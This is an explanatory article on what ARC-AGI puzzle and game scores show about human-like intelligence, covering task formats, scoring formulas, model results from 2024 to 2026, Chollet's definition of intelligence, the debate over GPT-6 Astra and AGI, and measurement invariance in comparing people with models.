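# What ARC-style puzzle scores show about human-like intelligence and about progress between AI models

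## What ARC-style tasks are and how they are scored

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI) is a collection of small abstract puzzles that test how well a person or a computer program can work out an unfamiliar rule. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing AI systems. Most benchmarks at the time tested particular skills or the recall of facts. Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the psychologists' term for the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, and he designed the puzzles around a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with the breadth of human abilities.

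The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the benchmark, runs competitions on it and tests commercial models. Four large developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) published ARC-AGI scores alongside their models in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). People use these scores to judge how close a model comes to human abilities and how much it improves on the previous model. The scores are percentages, but they do not measure the same thing in every version of the benchmark.

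### A grid puzzle worked through

In the first two versions of ARC, every task is a set of coloured grids. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule turns it into. The solver then has to infer the rule and draw the output grid for a test input. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, in up to ten colours. Tasks usually have two to five demonstration pairs (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), and the median is three.

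Here is an invented task, easier than most real ones, as a person would see it:

```
Pair 1    🟩🟩⬛⬛⬛⬛       🟪🟪⬛⬛⬛⬛
          🟩⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩   →   🟪⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩
          ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩       ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩

Pair 2    🟩⬛⬛⬛🟩🟩       🟩⬛⬛⬛🟪🟪
          🟩⬛⬛⬛🟩🟩   →   🟩⬛⬛⬛🟪🟪
          🟩⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛       🟩⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛

Pair 3    🟩⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩       🟪⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩
          🟩⬛🟩🟩⬛⬛   →   🟪⬛🟩🟩⬛⬛
          🟩⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛       🟪⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛

Test      ⬛⬛🟩⬛⬛⬛
          🟩⬛🟩🟩⬛🟩   →   ?
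          🟩⬛🟩⬛⬛🟩
          ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩
```

Every input holds some separate green shapes, and in each output one of them has turned magenta. Pair 1 suggests that the shape on the left changes, but in pair 2 it is the one on the right. Perhaps any shape of three or more cells changes? That fits pair 1 and fails on pair 2, where a three-cell bar stays green. The same bar rules out "the tallest shape", and pair 3 rules out "the widest", since the upright bar changes there and the flat one beside it does not. Size still fits: the shape with the most cells turns magenta and the rest stay as they were. The shapes in the test grid have two, four and three cells, so the middle one changes:

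```
Answer    ⬛⬛🟪⬛⬛⬛
          🟩⬛🟪🟪⬛🟩
          🟩⬛🟪⬛⬛🟩
          ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩
```

To solve this, a solver only needs to know that touching cells of one colour form an object, and how to count and compare cells. The designers call such notions core knowledge priors. These are basic ideas of object, number and simple geometry that children typically acquire before the age of four, according to Chollet and colleagues. The tasks should require no other knowledge, including language or facts about the world.

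A model usually gets no picture. In ARC Prize's tests it receives each grid as rows of integers, one integer per colour. ARC Prize (2025) gives 3 as the code for green and 6 for magenta, and 0 stands for black. The same task then looks like this, apart from the brackets and commas around the rows:

```
Pair 1    3 3 0 0 0 0        6 6 0 0 0 0
          3 0 0 0 0 3   →    6 0 0 0 0 3
          0 0 0 0 0 3        0 0 0 0 0 3

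Pair 2    3 0 0 0 3 3        3 0 0 0 6 6
          3 0 0 0 3 3   →    3 0 0 0 6 6
          3 0 0 0 0 0        3 0 0 0 0 0

Pair 3    3 0 0 0 0 3        6 0 0 0 0 3
          3 0 3 3 0 0   →    6 0 3 3 0 0
          3 0 0 0 0 0        6 0 0 0 0 0

Test      0 0 3 0 0 0        Answer    0 0 6 0 0 0
          3 0 3 3 0 3                  3 0 6 6 0 3
          3 0 3 0 0 3                  3 0 6 0 0 3
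          0 0 0 0 0 3                  0 0 0 0 0 3
```

The answer must match the correct grid in its dimensions and in every cell, so a grid with 23 of 24 cells correct scores zero. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and some tasks have more than one test grid. Of the candidate tasks that Chollet and colleagues tried out on people for the second version, 68% had one and most of the others had two. Commercial models receive the task and answer directly with a grid. ARC Prize does not let them run code or search the web unless it declares this for a particular test.

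### The three versions and their task sets

ARC Prize sorts its tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. Official scores for commercial models come from the semi-private tasks, which are unpublished. Testing these models means sending the tasks to the providers' servers, and ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time even though it requires providers to retain no data. Only a few trusted parties can access the private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to decide the competitions.

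| Version | Released | Format | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | static grids | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | 100 tasks, added in 2024 | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | static grids | a training set and 120 evaluation tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | interactive games | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules harder to find, partly because the first public competition had exposed a weakness. The best entry of 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly through brute-force search, in which programs try huge numbers of combinations of ready-made grid operations. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the tasks might be solvable with computing power and little abstract reasoning.

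Most of the new tasks combine several rules or steps. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects in it and fits each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue within the grid, such as the colour of the outlines, determines which side. Some tasks include a legend of small rectangles with holes, each showing the colour for any shape with the same number of holes. In others, the solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the previous one ended up. The people who tried these tasks took 2.7 minutes on average to complete one.

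Each task in ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the foundation's benchmark, is a small turn-based game with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player gets no demonstration pairs and has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

Scores on the public tasks are a poor substitute for official scores, and how much they differ varies by version. ARC Prize describes the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 as easier than the semi-private ones, and those of ARC-AGI-2 as closely matched. Its documents on ARC-AGI-3 conflict. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the games, describes the public games as materially easier, but the foundation's later testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private games and says the foundation expects models to score lower on them.

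### A game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 screen is a grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell; a model specifies a click with two numbers from 0 to 63. The screen changes only after the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what earlier ones taught. The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

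The game code-named tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees coloured blocks with no explanation, and has to press keys and watch what changes to work out which block they control, what the guards do, and what ends the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an experimental run, not counted towards the official score, in which the model could write its own programs. The model first wrote code to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move, and checked its predictions against the screen.

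In the official test at launch, every model got the same short prompt, which began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explained how to submit a move and told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

To check whether a player could win by pressing keys at random, the developers ran automated random play for up to a million steps per game. They aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they tolerated lucky wins in tutorials. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

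### How a game turns into a percentage

For static grids, the score is the percentage of tasks solved. For the games, *ARC-AGI-3* introduces a measure called relative human action efficiency, which is how few moves a solver needs compared with the human baseline. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, or use any tools it has, without lowering its score.

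In plain notation, the paper's formula is:

```
Level score    S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Game score     E = the smaller of
                   (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)   and
                   (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Total score    T = the average of E over all games
```

Here *h* is the human baseline, in actions, for the level, *a* is the number of actions the model took, *n* is the number of levels in the game, and *k* is the number the model completed. A level the model did not complete scores zero.

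In an invented example, five people who have never seen a game complete the fourth of its six levels in 18, 21, 24, 30 and 41 actions. The baseline is the third-best result, 24. If only four people had finished, the baseline would still be the third-best result, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes the higher of the two middle action counts when the number of finishers is even. A model completes the level in 40 actions, which gives a ratio of 24/40 = 0.6. The ratio is squared to give 0.36, so the model scores 36% for the level. If it had needed 48 actions, twice the baseline, it would have scored 25%.

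Later levels weigh more. In a game with six levels, the fourth has a weight of 4 out of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, so the 36% adds 4 × 0.36 / 21, or about 6.9 percentage points, to the game score. If the model matched the human baseline on the first three levels and got stuck on the fifth, its game score would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 1.44) / 21, about 35%. Even with perfect efficiency on the four completed levels, it could not score above 10/21, about 48%, because the first term in the game formula limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed.

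Squaring the ratio penalizes wasted moves heavily. To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human. On the invented level, the limit is 120 actions, and a model that finished on the last of these would score (24/120)², or 4%. A total close to zero therefore mostly reflects levels that the model never completed.

Higher totals are harder to interpret. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels of every six-level game and then fails scores 6/21, or about 29%. A model that completes every level of every game but takes 1.87 times as many actions as the baseline also scores about 29%. Telling these two cases apart requires the results for each level.

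A model that beats the baseline on a level earns extra credit, which can make up for a weaker level in the same game, so a total of 100% does not mean that the model matched the baseline on every level. The maximum score for a level is not quite clear. The formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%, while the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation set the limit at 115%.

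The rules have also changed since launch. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human result as the baseline and allowed no extra credit. Under those rules, the invented level has a baseline of 21 actions, and the model's 40 actions score 28% instead of 36%.

### Scores from December 2024 to November 2026

An ARC-AGI-3 score means little without the name of the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Many scores also come with a reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works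 on a problem before answering. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort.

| Date | Model | Version | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, lower compute | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% | none |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, higher compute | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% | none |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | none |
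| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | none |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | none |
| March 2026 | four leading models | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.1–0.5% | common prompt, no added harness |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, high effort | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard |
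| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | Standard |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The two rows for o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model, differ only in computing power. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the lower score came from 6 samples per task and the higher one from 1,024, with roughly 172 times the compute. The released o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but Chollet and colleagues do not generally treat scores below 5% on that version as meaningful, because a few accidentally correct answers can produce them.

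The latest figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that doesn't state which harness produced the ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the last column relies on other sources. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The Decoder reported that official scores that July used no provider-specific settings, so Claude Opus 5 must have run under the same kind of condition. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for both set-ups in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

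Small differences between rows deserve some caution, partly because ARC Prize runs each test once rather than averaging several runs. Each task also carries noticeable weight. On the semi-private sets, one task is worth one percentage point in ARC-AGI-1 and about 0.8 points in ARC-AGI-2, where a score of 95.8% corresponds to roughly 115 of 120 tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a single game can change the total by up to 1.8 points.

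## Stating what a score is supposed to show

"The model scored 96% on ARC-AGI-2" is a fact about one test run. People usually cite such a fact in support of something larger, and the larger claims differ in how much evidence they need besides the score. Here are five of them, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| The model solved these tasks | A record of the test conditions |
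| It would solve new tasks of the same kind | Enough tasks, all new to the model and typical of their kind |
| It has the ability that the test is meant to measure | Signs that success takes this ability, and that scores predict success on other tasks that take it |
| It has the ability in the way people have it | Evidence on how the model reached its answers, right and wrong |
| It is as intelligent as a person | Tests across the whole range of what people can do and learn |

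### From solved tasks to an ability

A statement that a model solved certain tasks is a factual record as long as it includes the test conditions. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved ARC-AGI-3 in the run that used OpenAI's own memory features, but not in the run on the Standard harness.

Predicting success on new tasks is harder. At its lower compute setting, o3-preview scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks. If those tasks were a random draw from a large pool, its score on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 84%. ARC Prize also tested the system on the 400 public tasks, where it scored 82.8%. The public tasks are easier, but the model may also have already known some of them, and the two scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

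Puzzles "of the same kind" can also differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. In December 2024, Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute, while a smart person would still score over 95%. Only the puzzles' rules had become harder. The o3 that OpenAI released, a different model from the one tested earlier, scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Reading the earlier result as "can solve ARC-style grid puzzles" would have defined the kind far too broadly.

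A program can also solve new tasks of the right kind without having fluid intelligence. The brute-force programs of 2020, for example, solved hidden tasks and presumably would have solved more like them, but brute-force search is not fluid intelligence.

The other half of the evidence for an ability is what psychologists call validity, roughly whether test scores predict performance outside the test. Chollet (2019) introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and listed validity there among the things he had not established. He proposed large studies of people, like those behind IQ tests, and later a check on whether AI systems' scores translate into usefulness elsewhere.

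In the same paper, Chollet predicted that if a program reached human level on ARC, people could teach it a wide range of everyday tasks from a handful of demonstrations. His evidence was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do on cognitive tasks in general. He called the prediction highly speculative and compared it to the AI pioneer Allen Newell's unfulfilled hope in 1973 that progress in computer chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities.

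Chollet's argument relies on a correlation found in people. The ability that lets them solve the puzzles also helps with much else, so a short test can stand in for a long list of skills. Whether the correlation holds for a machine depends on whether the machine solves the puzzles in a similar way (psychologists study a more general version of this problem under the name of measurement invariance). Matching scores can't show whether it does, so the evidence has to come from the process, for example from the rules that models state when asked to explain their answers, or from the pattern of their mistakes. Chollet relied on mistakes when he judged o3-preview in 2024. Even with lots of compute, the model failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some very easy ones, and he took this as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence.

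A machine could be as intelligent as a person, and match people at everything, while working in a very different way. But then researchers couldn't infer its general ability from a few hundred puzzles, and would have to test the whole range of abilities directly.

### Chollet's definition in words and symbols

Chollet built ARC to compare machines with people on intelligence, which he defines as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account how hard the generalization is and how much the system had to start with. The definition includes efficiency because skill alone can mislead. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. ARC Prize explains that developers who can give a system unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can "buy" any level of skill, which hides how well the system itself generalizes.

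The formula relies on a concept from algorithmic information theory. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does so with y already available. In plain notation:

```
Intelligence      I  = the average, over all tasks in the range, of
                         w · θ · Σ prob(C) · GD / (P + E)

Generalization    GD = H(solution | training solution, initial system)
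difficulty             / H(solution)

Priors            P  = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)]
                         / H(solution)

Experience        E  = Σ [H(solution | system at step t)
                          − H(solution | system and data at step t)]
                         / H(solution)
```

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as success on the task, and *w* is a weight that makes skill levels comparable between tasks. The solution is the shortest program that reaches θ. The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, whether or not it works on anything else. *C* is a curriculum, meaning one particular course of training, and the sum in the first line covers every curriculum that gets the system to θ, weighted by its probability. The sum for experience covers the steps of one curriculum. Leaving out the averaging,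 each task contributes:

```
skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)
```

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems both solve it. System A starts with 200 of those bits, gets 300 from its training examples and works out the other 500 itself. As fractions of the solution's length, its priors are 0.2, its experience is 0.3 and its generalization difficulty is 0.5. With θ and *w* both set to 1 and only one possible curriculum, the task contributes 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 to A's intelligence. System B starts with 800 bits, gets 100 from training and works out 100, so the task contributes 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. Both systems get full marks on the task, but by Chollet's measure A did nine times as well as B.

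An ARC percentage measures only the skill part of this formula. Chollet acknowledged that ARC doesn't quantify the generalization difficulty of its tasks, and considered it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full. The other parts are also hard to calculate because no general method can compute the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary string. Outsiders also don't know in detail what went into training a commercial model.

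Chollet avoided this problem by keeping the other terms roughly equal instead of measuring them. If people and machines bring the same small set of core knowledge priors to the test, and neither has practised the tasks, then a difference in skill is evidence of a difference in intelligence. On this basis, he claims in his abstract that ARC "enables fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans". The assumption was reasonable for a hand-written program in 2019, but it is much harder to defend for a model trained on a large share of the public internet, where anyone can download ARC's public tasks. One could count that training as experience, or treat the trained model as the initial system and count the training as priors. Either way, it belongs in the denominator, and nobody knows how large it is.

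ARC-AGI-3 does measure one part of the denominator, the experience a player gains inside the game. It counts the player's actions to show, in ARC Prize's words, "how much experience with an environment was required". The count doesn't include what the player brought to the game, whether from pretraining or from years of playing video games.

Not everyone accepts the definition, either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, grants that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. So even someone who could compute Chollet's quantity for a model would have to argue that it is what people mean by intelligence.

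### The AGI dispute of September 2026

ARC Prize now makes a more modest claim than Chollet did in his abstract. It says the benchmark series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a low score shows that a gap remains, but a high score only shows that there is no longer a gap on this test. One reader made the same point in a comment on Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026), using Karl Popper's account of science to argue that the benchmark can refute the claim that a model has human-level intelligence but can't prove it.

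OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later see this model as the arrival of AGI, and NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The headline of Axios' report (2026) on the launch included the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era."

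The Next Web went a bit too far in writing that OpenAI had declared the AGI era on the strength of the ARC-AGI-3 score. Brockman gave a personal opinion and left users to decide for themselves, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in the year that AGI is "not a super useful term", as Gizmodo recalled. The launch post also cites several other benchmarks. Still, many readers will have seen 99.9% on a test with "AGI" in its name next to talk of an AGI era, and concluded that the score showed the model was AGI.

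ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it had not changed its standard after seeing the result.

With OpenAI's memory features and at maximum effort, Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games at least "as efficiently as a human can" by the foundation's own measure. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it needed about half as many. Before the launch, the foundation's researchers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even in games that an AI could finish. The foundation still considered the "any skill" half of its definition open. The games have fixed rules and definite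 goals, and the foundation notes that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts the ARC-AGI-3 games with a study of AI agents working as independent researchers. In six-day runs with budgets of $3,000, the agents reviewed literature, ran experiments and wrote papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers would have rejected the results. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this sort of open-ended work. However, Buntz's publication had covered the study before Astra came out, so the study is weak evidence about Astra.

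Two months before the launch, Alberto took a harder line, writing that there is no AGI until models have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, "and even then, we may have to wait". He complained that AI companies had switched to economic definitions of AGI, such as doing most of an average office worker's job. Someone using that definition and someone using ARC Prize's could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about whether a model is AGI. Within months, models came close to meeting Alberto's condition. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was solving nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 and, with its provider's memory features, had reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3.

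Low scores are less conclusive than the comparison with Popper suggests, because a low score refutes only a claim about the model together with its harness. Someone who saw only Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness could have concluded that the model was much worse than people at these games, and the run with memory features would have proved them wrong. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions too, since the harness supplies all the information a player needs and the model only has to decide what to write down. That requirement is defensible, but it adds to the definition of AGI, and the score doesn't establish it.

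### Passing every test that people find easy

Some people think that a machine that does everything we would call intelligent in a person is intelligent, and that looking for something behind the performance is misguided. This functional view has a long history in AI. Chollet cites Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Defenders of the view often complain of an "AI effect", in which critics decide, whenever a machine masters a task, that the task never required intelligence.

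Chollet argued in 2019 that the critics have a point. People have to be good at learning to become very good at chess, so we rightly take their chess skill as a sign of intelligence. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers' intelligence. By this argument, no fixed list of tasks is an adequate test of intelligence, because developers can prepare a system for anything on the list.

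Five years later, in his December 2024 post on o3, he proposed a criterion that looks purely functional. He wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". This criterion fits the benchmark's design principle, which ARC Prize (2025) calls "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" and contrasts with benchmarks that test for superhuman or specialized knowledge.

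The criterion doesn't include priors, experience or how the machine reaches its answers. But it addresses Chollet's own 2019 objection because it covers tasks that nobody has invented yet, which developers can't train a system on directly. If people repeatedly tried in earnest to invent tasks that were easy for humans but hard for the system, and failed, the best explanation would be that the system generalizes about as well as people do, at least on easy tasks.

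The criterion still has some weaknesses. Failing to create a task that is easy for people but hard for AI doesn't prove that creating one is impossible, so the criterion can only become more likely to hold. "Easy" and "hard" also need thresholds. Finally, tasks that regular people find easy exclude most of what people spend years learning, such as surgery or running a company. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that a human can acquire, so a machine could meet the criterion without meeting the definition.

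### Trying the criterion on Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November 2026, amounts to a large attempt to find such tasks. It contains 544 questions that should be simple for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 questions include an image and 228 are text only.

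The researchers started from social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by leading models, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers then expanded each question they kept into a family of four close variants.

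The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. The same model can complete ARC-AGI-3 with a perfect score.

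Whether Chollet's criterion holds depends on what "hard for AI" means. In mid-2026, people could still write easy questions that leading models sometimes got wrong, so the exercise had not become impossible. But a question that the best models answer correctly 97 times out of 100 isn't hard for them in the way that ARC-AGI-2 was hard for o3. All five models scored 100% on the paper's measure of a model's best performance over repeated tries, so they have the abilities that the questions require but don't use them reliably.

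The drop from about 97% to 86% is also less dramatic than it looks. Any score below 100% falls when a model has to be right several times in a row. A model that randomly gets 3% of questions wrong will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Most people would make occasional mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues describe the questions as ones that a majority of people can complete, which leaves room for quite a few human errors. We would need to know how people do on the same families under the same rule before counting the drop against AI.

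Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas attributes 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. These failures count against the claim that a model can do everything people find easy. It is less clear what they show about fluid intelligence, since a blind person could reason well and still fail most of the picture questions. The paper's list of categories includes recognizing abstract relationships such as "A is to B as C is to D", which is close to what ARC's puzzles test, but the final exam has no questions in that category.

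If questions are chosen because models fail them, models will almost inevitably look worse than people. A search for questions that people fail might turn up just as many oddities. *FlowBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about where things are in a scene, found that GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on real scenes, although people beat all the base models on simulated ones. When asked which object is closer to another, people were correct 87% of the time and Astra 94%. On questions that involve a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie near a given one, accuracy fell to 71% for people but only to 86% for Astra. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

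People made some mistakes that would look absurd in a model. When a movement in the scene changed which object was nearer to the viewer, they answered correctly only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer had been correct before the movement. Researchers evidently need to measure what people find easy rather than assume it. Two participants also said that judging centimetres from a single image felt unnatural, so a question that tests spatial understanding in a model may partly test something else in a person.

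## Checking whether a test means the same for people and machines

Long before AI, psychologists dealt with questions that test different things in different people. For example, a reasoning puzzle with difficult vocabulary may mostly test reasoning in native speakers and mostly test English in recent immigrants. Psychologists therefore check for measurement invariance before comparing two groups, which means checking that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both. Comparing a person's ARC score with a model's also requires measurement invariance, which ARC's designers have largely assumed.

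### How psychologists build an intelligence test

The makers of an intelligence test start from a construct, the ability or trait they want to measure, such as fluid intelligence. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so they write items (single questions or tasks) that people with more of the ability should solve more often. They give the items to a sample of the people the test is meant for and fit a statistical model to the answers to estimate how strongly each item depends on the construct. Then they drop or rewrite the weak items and try again. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle in *Position* and note that test makers usually hold back some of the data to avoid keeping items that worked in one sample only by luck.

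The last step is to set norms, which turn a raw number of correct answers into a comparison with the sample. Most modern IQ tests set the average to 100 and the standard deviation to 15, so someone with a score of 115 did better than about 84% of the sample. Converting a machine's raw score to an IQ only makes sense if the items work the same way for machines as for people. Even among people, norms only apply to the group they came from. As Sühr and colleagues point out, nobody would use the SAT, built for older teenagers, to assess young children.

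ARC went through only part of this process. Chollet chose a construct and wrote items for it, and ARC Prize later tested tasks on people. But a score on the grid puzzles is the percentage of tasks solved, without a fitted model to estimate how strongly each task depends on fluid intelligence.

### The factor model and Meredith's definition

The fitted model is often a factor model. For a test with one construct, Sühr and colleagues write it like this:

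```
Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ · ξ + εᵢ
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xᵢ | the score on item *i*, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| ξ (xi) | the test-taker's level of the construct, with 0 as the average |
| αᵢ (alpha) | the intercept: the expected score on the item when ξ is 0, which is high for easy items |
| λᵢ (lambda) | the loading: how much the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit |
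| εᵢ (epsilon) | everything else that affects the answer, such as a lucky guess or a slip |

Suppose an item has an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 0.2. A person of average ability then has a 50% chance of solving it, and a person one unit above average has a 70% chance. An item with a loading of 0 reveals nothing about the construct, however hard it is. (A straight line would eventually predict chances above 100%, so test makers normally use a curve for right-or-wrong items. The line is just easier to follow.)

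The psychologist William Meredith defined measurement invariance in 1993. In the version that Sühr and colleagues give, a test is invariant with respect to a group *g* if

```
F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)     for all x, y and g
```

*F* is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the answer *X* is at or below a value *x*, and *y* is a level of the construct. Under this definition, if we know how able test-takers are, learning their group should not change our prediction of their answers. One group can still be more able and score higher on average, because the definition only rules out differences between equally able members of the two groups.

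Only some weaker kinds of invariance justify comparing averages. "Metric" invariance requires only that the loadings match, while "scalar" invariance requires the intercepts to match as well. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, sets scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers in ordered categories, as the minimum for comparing human and model scores directly. Matching loadings are not enough because the intercepts can still differ. If the loading stays at 0.2 for both groups but the intercept is 0.5 for people and 0.8 for models, models of average ability solve the item 80% of the time, while equally able people solve it 50% of the time.

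### Equal totals, different abilities

Suppose an invented test has four items and we could observe ability directly, on a scale from 0 to 10. Test-takers solve an item whenever their ability is at least as high as its difficulty. Difficulty serves as the intercept here, except that a higher number means a harder item.

| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | Person with ability 3 | Model with ability 7 |
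|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spot the larger of two shapes | 1 | 9 | solved | failed |
| B: draw a line around an obstacle | 2 | 8 | solved | failed |
| C: apply a rule with twelve steps | 4 | 5 | failed | solved |
| D: find the one odd row among 200 | 6 | 6 | failed | solved |
| **Total** | | | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

Someone who knew only the human difficulties would conclude from two correct answers that the test-taker's ability was at least 2 and below 4. This estimate is right for the person but far too low for the model. The estimate could also be too high. If items C and D had a difficulty of only 1 for models, perhaps because similar tasks were common in their training data, a model with an ability of 1 would get the same total.

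The test also fails Meredith's definition, because a person with an ability of 7 solves all four items, while a model with the same ability solves only two.

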